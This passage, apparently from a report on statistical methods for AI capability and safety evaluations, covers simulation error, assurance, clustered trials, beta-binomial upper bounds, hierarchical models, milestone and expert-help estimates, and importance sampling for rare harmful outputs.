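Because a simulation uses a finite number of runs, its estimate of power varies by chance. If the true power is *P*, the standard error is

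√(*P*(1 − *P*)/*S*).

At 80 percent power, a power estimate from 1,000 simulation runs has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 80 percent could easily come from a design with a true power of 78 or 82 percent. The error is largest at 50 percent power, where it is 1.6 points for 1,000 runs. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many (*Efficient and flexible simulation-based sample size determination for clinical trials*, 2019).

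Kaur estimated 22.6 percent power for comparing harmful-output rates of 1 and 0.5 percent on 520 prompts, using 8,000 simulation runs. The estimate's standard error is about 0.5 points, which gives a 95 percent range of 21.7 to 23.5 percent. This comparison is simple enough that the power can also be calculated exactly, by adding the probabilities of all significant results. The exact power is 23.4 percent, just inside that range.

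The number of runs needed depends on how much simulation error is acceptable. A standard error of half a percentage point requires 6,400 runs if power is 80 percent and 10,000 if it is 50 percent. Checking the false positive rate by simulating data with no effect often requires more runs than estimating power, because small differences in that rate matter. With 1,000 runs, the estimate for a test whose true false positive rate is 5 percent will often fall anywhere from 3.6 to 6.4 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish 5 percent from 6 percent.

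Researchers seldom explain how they chose the number of simulation runs. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed one year of articles in a statistics journal and found that, of the 87 simulation studies that reported their number of runs, only four justified it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, used 200 runs for each power estimate, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points at 80 percent power.

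Simulation error matters most when the estimated power is close to the target. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* aimed for a 90 percent chance of recovering the correct ranking. It set the minimum sample size for its human evaluation at 80 because 300 simulation runs at that size gave an estimate of 92 percent. That estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below 90 percent. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency* has a stricter rule. It calculates a lower 95 percent confidence bound on power for each set of assumptions and uses the lowest bound, which is 90.1 percent for its planned design.

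### Errors that more runs cannot fix

More simulation runs bring the estimate closer to the power the study would have if the assumptions were true. At 80 percent power, a million runs would reduce the standard error to 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate would still be wrong if the assumptions were wrong.

In the three-stage trial, suppose the evaluator recruits 291 people per group to get 80 percent power, but every stage is harder than expected. Strong participants pass each stage with probability 0.5 and weak ones with probability 0.1, and the AI system again adds 0.1 to each probability. The completion rates are then 6.3 percent without the AI system and 11.2 percent with it, and the power is 68 percent. This 12-point shortfall is about nine times the simulation error from 1,000 runs.

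A pilot study can help estimate the success rate, but a small one leaves a wide range of possible values. If five of 40 pilot participants complete the task, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 4 to 27 percent. Card and colleagues therefore recommend calculating power for a range of values. The evaluator can vary the success rates, the spread of skill and the amount of dropout, and choose a sample size that gives enough power in the least favourable case they consider plausible.

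*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares deceptive attacks by people and by a language model. To plan the study, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets for each possible sample size, using a pilot to estimate how much results varied. They also compared a fixed arrangement of statements and topics with a looser one. The actual study differed from the plan. The researchers had to exclude 24 percent of the data, more than they had expected, which left 501 attack sequences. They also used an alpha of 1 percent for the results they reported, instead of the planned 5 percent. For a two-sided test, that change alone would reduce 80 percent power to about 59 percent.

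Such surprises are common enough to plan for. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, chose its sample size by simulation but overestimated how many participants would complete the main tasks.

The simulated analysis also has to match the claim. *The Dice Roll Method* combines results from eight prompts and three models in each simulated test, so even three repetitions give 72 observations and power soon approaches its maximum. The study describes these power estimates as an upper bound, because a test of one prompt on one model would have much less data. To make a separate claim about each task, an evaluator needs to simulate a separate test for each one.

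Observed power is no more informative when it is estimated by simulation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of computer-generated and human-written labels. They simulated new data from the model fitted to those ratings and found more than 99 percent power to detect the difference they had already observed. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of language models as evaluators of counselling, also includes simulated power based on its fitted models but does not use it to support its conclusions.

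Simulation can still be useful after a study if the effect size is not taken from the study's own results. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) estimates the power of published studies this way, from their sample sizes and a set of chosen effect sizes. Readers of a null result can likewise estimate the study's power to detect the smallest uplift that would concern them.

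### Averaging power over plausible effects

Evaluators rarely know how large an effect to expect, but they can assign a probability to each plausible effect size and average the power over all of them. Medical statisticians call this average "assurance". It is the probability that the study will produce a significant result, given what the evaluator believes about the effect size beforehand. To calculate it by simulation, the evaluator draws a new effect size according to the assigned probabilities at the start of each run, then continues as before.

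Suppose the evaluator in the three-stage trial thinks the AI system is equally likely to raise the probability of passing each stage by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percentage points. The table uses the normal formula and assumes no dropout.

| Increase at each stage | Completion rate with the AI system | Power, 100 per group | Power, 300 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 14.5% | 17% | 33% |
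| 10 points | 18.5% | 43% | 81% |
| 15 points | 23.2% | 74% | 99% |
| 20 points | 28.8% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| **Assurance** | | **47%** | **64%** |

The average increase is 10 points. With 300 people per group, the trial has 81 percent power to detect that increase, but its overall chance of a significant result, called assurance, is only 64 percent. Power cannot exceed 100 percent, so high power at larger effects cannot make up for low power at smaller ones. Even an unlimited number of participants could not raise assurance above 81 percent, because the evaluator puts a 20 percent probability on no effect, in which case the test is significant only 5 percent of the time.

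The same probabilities can be used to interpret a null result. After a non-significant result with 100 people per group, the probability that the system has no effect would rise from 20 to only 36 percent, and the probability that it adds 10 points at each stage would still be 21 percent. With 300 per group, those probabilities would be 52 and 10 percent, but the probability that the system adds 5 points at each stage would still be 37 percent.

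Assurance can be high because the evaluator expects a large effect. If they put a 90 percent probability on an increase of 20 points and 10 percent on an increase of 10 points, 100 people per group would give 89 percent assurance, but the trial would still miss the smaller increase more than half the time. An average can hide such weaknesses, and *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends against averaging a method's performance over different true values. An evaluator who wants to avoid false reassurance should choose the sample size by the power to detect the smallest effect that would matter, and can also report assurance.

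## Trials that are not independent

The requirement of 299 straight failures assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict another. AI evaluations often break this assumption. Evaluators rarely have hundreds of separate tasks, so they run the same task many times or write many versions of one prompt. A model that fails the first version will probably fail the rest, so a long run of failures can be weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

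### Where the correlation comes from

Kaur points out that benchmark prompts usually come from a small number of templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one wording tends to refuse close variants.

Repeated runs of one task are often even more alike. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. With the standard set-up, the model earned full credit all five times on 42 tasks, four times on two tasks, and never on the other six. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the test environment and random sampling of the model's output among the reasons repeats can differ.

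A fault in the scaffolding can make every trial fail. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a bug prevents the model from submitting any answer. A fully capable model then has at least a 2 percent chance of producing no successes, no matter how many trials the evaluator runs. A positive control run on the same scaffolding would probably reveal the bug.

Copies of one model share the same weights, and so the same weaknesses. This doesn't matter when the evaluator wants to know about that model, but it means that ten copies working as attackers can't be counted as ten independent attackers. If the copies can also exchange messages, one copy's wrong conclusion that a task is impossible may lead the others to give up. Results can also be correlated when one participant in a biology trial attempts several stages, or when an adaptive attack campaign uses successive prompts.

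### Ten tasks and the eleventh

Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks 100 times each and the model fails all 1,000 trials. This is strong evidence about those ten tasks. The 95 percent upper bound on their average success rate is 0.3 percent, and the bound for any one of them is 3 percent.

The evaluator usually wants to make a claim about a wider family of tasks, but 1,000 failed trials on ten tasks cover only ten members of it. Suppose the model always solves 26 percent of the tasks in the family and never solves the rest. There is then about a 5 percent chance that ten randomly chosen tasks include none it can solve. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of tasks the model can solve is therefore 26 percent, the same as if the evaluator had run each task once. If the evaluator had instead run 1,000 randomly chosen tasks once each and seen no successes, the bound would be 0.3 percent.

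Even the 26 percent figure holds only if the evaluator chose the tasks at random from a defined family. In practice, evaluators use the tasks they can find or build. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) shuffles completed benchmark results to see whether a subset of tasks would have led to the same decision as the full set. It cautions that this doesn't estimate performance on future tasks, which would require an explicit model of how those tasks are sampled.

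### Measuring the correlation

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. A cluster might contain all the runs of one task or all the prompts from one template. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. For trials that either succeed or fail,

ρ = (variance of the clusters' true success rates) / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the average success rate. If every cluster has the same success rate, ρ is 0. If the model always succeeds in some clusters and always fails in the others, ρ is 1.

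With *m* trials in each cluster, correlation multiplies the variance of the observed average by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average. The results in *cua-speedrun* imply a ρ of about 0.93 and a design effect of 4.7, so its 250 runs estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 53 independent ones.

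Whether a high ρ is good depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a ρ of 0.75 or more as good reliability, because the agent behaves consistently and most of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. For an evaluator trying to rule out a rare capability, the same value means repeating a task adds little information.

Clusters often differ in size, and the evaluator may not know ρ. Clustered standard errors avoid both problems by calculating the correlation directly from the scores. Miller gives the formula

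SE = √(SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If related questions tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. The increase on DROP implies that its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

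The right standard error also depends on which tasks the claim covers. In one session of *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent attempted each of the 128 tasks four times. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points for its success rate. If the researchers reran the same tasks, the standard error would be only about 1.0 point, because most results would repeat. For new tasks of the same kind, it rises to about 3.0 points, based on a ρ of about 0.66 implied by the within-task share of variance.

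When there are enough successes, evaluators can multiply the sample size calculated for independent trials by the design effect. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent took 341 people per group when everyone worked independently. If people worked in teams of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the study would need about 648 people per group.

### When there are no successes

Clustered standard errors shrink to zero when every trial fails, just as ordinary ones do.

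*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling whole clusters with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios, then the configurations within them, then individual runs. This corrects the false precision of resampling runs alone, but like other bootstraps, it gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a version that adds an invented individual to the data before resampling. If that individual's results include a success, the interval no longer has zero width, but its width depends on the results the researcher invented.

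Another shortcut is to multiply the 299 trials by the design effect, which gives 568 trials for clusters of ten and a ρ of 0.1. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial calculation is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

In this model, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and trials within the cluster are independent once that rate is fixed. The distribution's two parameters are

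*a* = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With an average rate of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.1, *a* is 0.09 and *b* is 8.91. More than half the clusters then have success rates below 1 in 10,000, while about 6 percent have rates above 5 percent.

The chance that a cluster of *m* trials contains no successes is

[*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)].

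A cluster of ten trials has a 93.2 percent chance of producing no successes, compared with 90.4 percent if the trials were independent. The evaluator needs 43 clusters, or 430 prompts, to bring the chance of no successes in any cluster (0.932 raised to the number of clusters) to 5 percent or less. That is 131 more prompts than independent trials would require, and 138 fewer than the number calculated from the design effect.

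The design effect overstates the number of trials needed because it measures variance. Correlated successes tend to occur in the same cluster, and a cluster with five successes adds much more to the variance than a cluster with one. But the chance of seeing no successes depends only on whether any cluster contains at least one, so the extra successes don't affect it.

The shortcut is at least cautious in this example, whereas ignoring the correlation would make the test too lenient. If the evaluator ran 30 clusters of ten and treated them as 300 independent trials, a model at the 1 percent threshold would pass 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With a ρ of 0.5, it would pass 41 percent of the time.

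The table shows the same calculation for other values of ρ, rounded up to whole clusters. The last column shows the 95 percent upper bound on the average success rate after 430 failures in 43 clusters.

| ρ | Clusters of ten needed to rule out 1% | Prompts | Prompts by the design-effect shortcut | Upper bound after 430 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 299 | 0.69% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 370 | 434 | 0.85% |
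| 0.1 | 43 | 430 | 568 | 0.99% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 560 | 837 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 103 | 1,030 | 1,645 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 231 | 2,310 | 2,721 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 299 | 2,990 | 2,990 | 6.7% |

These figures depend on the beta distribution as well as on ρ. Other distributions can have the same average rate of 1 percent and ρ of 0.1. For example, a model could solve 0.1 percent of tasks every time and the others 0.9 percent of the time, a pattern that takes 33 clusters to rule out. Or it could be unable to solve 91 percent of tasks and solve the others 11 percent of the time, which takes 47 clusters to rule out. The true requirement could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 43, although all of these figures are below the shortcut's 57.

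### Finding a value for ρ

The main difficulty is that a run with no successes contains no information about ρ unless the evaluator already knows the success rate. Every trial has the same result, so there is no variation to divide between and within clusters. A run of 430 failures could come from a very low success rate with independent trials or from a higher rate with strongly correlated ones. The formula for ρ divides zero by zero, and an evaluator who took this to mean "no correlation" would make no correction.

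The evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from other data. Easier tasks of the same kind produce enough successes for this, but ρ may change with difficulty. Suppose that skill on the task and luck on the trial contribute equally to a score, that both are normally distributed, and that a trial succeeds when the score passes a threshold. If half of all trials succeed, ρ is 0.33. If the threshold is high enough that only 1 percent succeed, ρ is 0.12. Using the easier tasks' ρ here would lead the evaluator to run more trials than necessary.

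Evaluators can also estimate ρ from earlier models, but a weak model that occasionally succeeds by luck may have a lower ρ than a successor that reliably solves a few tasks and fails the rest. An evaluator who used the older model's value would then run too few trials.

A third option is to score partial progress, such as the number of steps completed before the model gets stuck. These scores vary even when no run succeeds, so they can be used to check whether repeated runs get stuck at the same point. They don't directly measure how correlated the final successes would be, because a model might reach the last step on many tasks but be able to finish only one.

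Published estimates vary widely. *Contain, Conform, Compare* implies a value of 0.66 and *cua-speedrun* implies 0.93, both for repeated runs of the same task. Miller's figures for MGSM imply about 0.28 for translations of the same question. None of these estimates comes from tasks with a success rate near 1 percent, so evaluators should calculate their bound for a range of values and report the resulting range.

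An evaluator with no credible estimate of ρ can count clusters instead of trials. If the clusters are a random sample and independent of each other, 299 clusters without a success rule out an average rate of 1 percent whatever ρ is, even with one trial in each. This approach, shown in the last row of the table, requires many clusters.

### More tasks or more repeats

For a fixed number of trials, it is usually better to run more tasks with fewer repeats of each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* shows that this minimizes the variance of an average score. The advantage is large when every trial fails. The table divides 1,000 failed trials between tasks and repeats in three ways and gives the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate across the wider family of tasks, again using the beta-binomial model.

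| 1,000 failures | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100 tasks, ten times each | 0.30% | 0.43% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Ten tasks, 100 times each | 0.30% | 1.3% | 5.7% | 26% |

With one trial per task, the bound doesn't depend on ρ, so the evaluator can avoid having to estimate it.

New tasks cost more than new runs, however, especially if an expert has to write and check each one. A standard formula for the number of repeats that gives the most precise average for a given budget is

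*m* = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of repeats per task is 30 when ρ is 0.1, 10 when it is 0.5, and about 3 when it is 0.9. These numbers are only a rough guide for a rare capability because, like the design effect, they are based on variance.

Repeats are also the right choice when the concern is one particular task. To find out whether a model can break into a specific system, the evaluator should have the model attack that system many times. Even a broad evaluation benefits from a few repeats per task, because evaluators need them to estimate ρ for tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

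A number of repeats that is enough to rank tasks may be too small to show that a capability is absent. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work in simulated workspaces, ran a pilot with 30 repeats on 40 tasks and settled on five for the main experiment. Average task scores from 30 and five repeats had a correlation of 0.92, so the tasks stayed in much the same order. But a task's two scores differed by 0.16 on average, and by more than 0.3 for six of the 40 tasks. Five failures on a single task are very weak evidence that an agent lacks the capability.

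*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew subsets of tasks from agent benchmarks, compared the resulting model rankings with those from the full benchmarks, and found diminishing returns from adding tasks. A ranking can settle once the gaps between models are clear, but the upper bound on a rare success rate keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of independent tasks. A benchmark large enough to rank models may therefore be far too small to rule out a dangerous capability.

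### Hierarchical models and their priors

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software developed by the UK AI Security Institute for analysing results with several layers, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The software fits a hierarchical Bayesian model to all the layers together. Each task has its own success rate, but the model assumes that the rates come from a shared distribution, so results on one task affect the estimates for the others. This sharing, called partial pooling, pulls extreme estimates based on few trials towards the group average.

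One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They tested four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model without a separate success rate for each task. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded more often at every difficulty level, while o1 improved only on easy and medium tasks.

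The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES* presents it as a way to evaluate reliably with less data, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with three simpler methods and reports that its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. But some of that stability comes from pooling and the priors, and an estimate can be stable because the data have little influence on it.

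This matters most when there are no successes. After allowing for the model's other terms, the GAIA model's prior for the spread of success rates implies a prior for ρ with a median of about 0.13 and a 90 percent probability of lying between 0.03 and 0.66. Data with plenty of successes and failures would largely override this prior, but with only failures, the range of ρ in the final estimate would come mostly from the prior. The evaluator would then have to justify the prior like any other borrowed value.

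The prior for the average success rate matters too. All three of Luettgau and colleagues' examples use a normal prior on the log-odds scale, centred on a success rate of 50 percent, with 95 percent of its probability between 12 and 88 percent. That is reasonable for a benchmark that models often pass, but it gives a rate below 1 percent a probability of about 2 in a million. An evaluator who used this prior for a single success rate and then saw 300 independent failures would get a median estimate of about 1.3 percent, which is higher than the exact 95 percent upper bound of 1.0 percent from the same data.

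Luettgau and colleagues encourage evaluators to state their priors, base them on knowledge of similar models and tasks, and check what results the priors predict before testing. For a rare capability, the evaluator would need a prior that allows very low rates, and should show how the bound changes under other reasonable priors.

They also recommend treating two models as equivalent if one model's 95 percent interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky with sparse data. Suppose two models each fail a task five times out of five. With a uniform prior, both intervals run from 0 to 39 percent, so the models would count as equivalent even though one might succeed a third of the time and the other never. A test against a stated margin would correctly be inconclusive.

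### Four harmful answers from Claude 2

The choice of unit can change the meaning of a result, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. According to Kaur's account of the card, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and it gave responses judged more harmful than a standard refusal to four of them. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a rate of 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

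But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card does not report how many of these were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. If each of the four flagged prompts had between one and five harmful responses and no other prompt had any, the rate would be between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. Dividing four by 1,640 would be correct only if each flagged prompt had exactly one harmful response, but the card notes that in one case the problem appeared in about half of the model's responses.

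Kaur argues that the rate per response is more relevant to deployment, because users receive responses. That is true for someone who asks once, but the prompt-level measure, which gives the model five chances to produce a harmful answer, is closer to the situation of an attacker who can resubmit a prompt until it works.

The ambiguity would have remained if Anthropic had found no harmful responses. Treating the prompts as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.91 percent, and treating all 1,640 responses as independent would give 0.18 percent. The correct bound for the rate per response would lie between these, depending on ρ. Kaur asks developers to report the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size. In a preliminary review of nine published disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found none that described how the trials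 depended on each other.

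## When the required number of trials cannot be run

Some thresholds require more trials than evaluators can afford. Showing that the chance of a success in 10,000 later attempts is below 5 percent takes about 584,000 straight failures, which would cost $58 million at $100 per run. With only *n* runs, an evaluator cannot distinguish a success rate well below 1/*n* from zero. A model whose success rate is a tenth of 1/*n* fails all *n* runs about 90 percent of the time, and one whose rate is a hundredth of 1/*n* does so about 99 percent of the time.

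Even very heavy sampling does not remove this limit. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. To estimate the chance of solving a problem at least once in up to 10,000 attempts, they drew over 10,000 answers per problem, because their method requires more samples than attempts.

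Their estimator for *k* attempts, given *s* successes in *n* samples, is

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C counts the ways of choosing *k* samples. It is zero for every *k* if there are no successes, and *k*/*n* if there is one. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its true chance of a success in 10,000 attempts is 9.5 percent. With 12,500 samples, the estimate would be zero 88 percent of the time and at least 80 percent otherwise. Such estimates are correct on average over many problems, but say little about any one of them.

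Engineers faced the same limit with software whose failure could kill people. A common target for flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft is a failure probability of at most one in a billion in a ten-hour flight. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs.

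Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which project a failure rate from the faults found and fixed so far, still required too much testing. The other idea was to run several separately written versions of a program. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 flights and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion flights. But Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low rates. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly called the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate through testing.

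Evaluators can use several methods to learn more from each trial. Each method depends on an assumption about the rare event, and evaluators can usually check that assumption only where successes are common enough to count.

### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a long task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates:

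P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁).

Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 10 percent success rate, so that the complete task succeeds once in 10,000 runs. With 100 runs at each milestone, the estimate of the complete task's success rate has a standard error of about 64 percent of the true rate. An evaluator would need about 24,000 complete runs to get the same precision.

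The method also gives a much lower upper bound when every run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty failures at a complete task would give a 97.5 percent upper bound of 8.8 percent. When the 40 failures are divided equally between four milestones, the upper bound for the complete task is 8.8 percent to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600. Phuong and colleagues' Bayesian bound, which used a uniform prior for each milestone, was below 1 in 2,700.

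This improvement relies on the agent doing as well from a prepared start as it would after reaching that point by itself. Suppose 8 percent of runs begin with a good plan that carries the agent through all four milestones, and the rest fail. If the evaluator starts each milestone from someone else's half-finished work, the agent has an 8 percent chance of finding a good plan each time. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 24,000, when the true rate is 8 percent. Starting each milestone from the agent's own successful runs would preserve the plan, but the evaluator can't do this if the agent has failed every run.

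The risk from repeated attempts also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. An agent that returns to the beginning after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Using the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for at least 169 later attempts if the agent has to start again, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. They count each try at a milestone as an attempt.

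The gap widens with more attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of completing a four-milestone task below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts requires about 1,200 failures if the agent starts again each time and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Real use is closer to the second case when the agent saves its files or a user restarts it where it stopped. All these figures assume that prepared starts are representative, that no other route to the goal exists, and that the agent's chance of success at a milestone never exceeds the tested rate, whatever happened earlier.

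### Expert help and a test of both methods

For tasks that an agent cannot solve even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed "expert best-of-*N*". At each step, the agent generates *N* possible actions, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. An expert chooses the first one that would make progress. Choosing the action in position *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by

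1 / [*i*(*i* + 1)],

so the first action contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The idea is that an agent that needs an improbable action has received more help.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes solve. The tests used 100 complete runs per task, 100 runs per milestone and three expert-guided runs with 16 possible actions at each step. The table gives half of the results. The actual success rate is based on whether the agent's final answer was correct.

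| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit (97.5%) | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

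Both methods underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. For seven tasks, even the milestone method's upper limit was below the actual success rate. Agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the prescribed order, and the method does not count those successes. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the upper limit was too low for just one task, the program modification. Only one run in 100 succeeded at that task under the stricter rule, so the discrepancy could be due to chance.

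This bias would produce false assurance. The tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the milestone method. Højmark and colleagues expect it to do worse on work such as debugging a large program, which can begin in many places. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25 percent or more, so the test gives little evidence about the size of the bias when successes are rare.

A more basic flaw of the expert method is that it at least halves the estimate at every step, even where almost any action would work. On repeated doubling, an expert who chose the first action eight times in a row would get the estimate of 0.4 percent, since (1/2)⁸ is 1 in 256. Højmark and colleagues argue that no other conversion from expert help to success rate can fix this, because adding trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, to an easy task would eventually make it appear to need as much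 help as a hard one.

The milestone method still ranked tasks well. Across all ten, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.06 for the expert method, which rated repeated doubling as harder than modifying a program. An evaluator can still use expert help to find where an agent gets stuck. If none of 16 proposed actions would make progress at some step, that is some evidence of inability, but the 95 percent upper bound on the share of useful actions at that step is 17 percent.

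### Making rare outputs common

Højmark and colleagues show that expert best-of-*N* resembles importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, but uses the wrong weights. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from a distribution *q* that produces the rare event often, then corrects for this by giving each output the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the output's probability under the original model. The average weight, counting outputs without the event as zero, estimates the event's probability.

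Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, and a modified version does so in half of its attempts. If all the harmful outputs have equal importance weights, 1,000 samples from the modified version estimate the original rate with a standard error of about 3 percent of its value. Sampling the original model directly would take a billion attempts to reach the same precision. But if the modified version almost never produces the kind of output that makes up nine-tenths of the original model's harmful outputs, the estimate will usually be about ten times too low. Its standard error will still look small, because the samples will usually contain no outputs of that kind.

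Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to whole completions from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They wanted to know how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. Their procedure, transition path sampling, cuts a completion short and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours harder or easier text by a known amount. They repeated this with ten strengths of bias in each direction and combined the results with 200,000 ordinary completions to reconstruct the original distribution.

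Dorman and colleagues also drew about 4.2 million ordinary completions, totaling about 400 million generated tokens, a similar number to the biased samples. Ordinary sampling found few or no examples at the extremes. The biased samples covered the whole range and gave estimates for completions that were orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. In the most extreme regions, however, doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some estimates by nearly their full value. The researchers think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, which may be enough to set a priority but is imprecise for a result close to a threshold.

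Many of the rare outputs in the samples repeated a syllable dozens of times. The model assigned this text a high probability even though it is unlike the training data. An evaluator could use such a pattern to build a filter.

The procedure needs a score that rises gradually as outputs approach the rare event. Reading difficulty works well, but a test that shows only whether an exploit works can't identify which failed attempts came closer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother proxy for such tests, which requires the evaluator to know what partial success looks like. An agent's run would also be harder to cut and restart than a 100-token story, because the evaluator would have to restore the state of every tool and file.

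### Reading probabilities instead of waiting for outcomes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A chance of one in a billion takes no longer to calculate than a chance of one in ten. This avoids the 1/*n* limit, but only for outputs the evaluator can write down in advance. A harmful answer could have millions of wordings, and adding up the probabilities of the known ones gives a lower bound on the total, while a claim of absence needs an upper bound. Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because the evaluator can list every answer.

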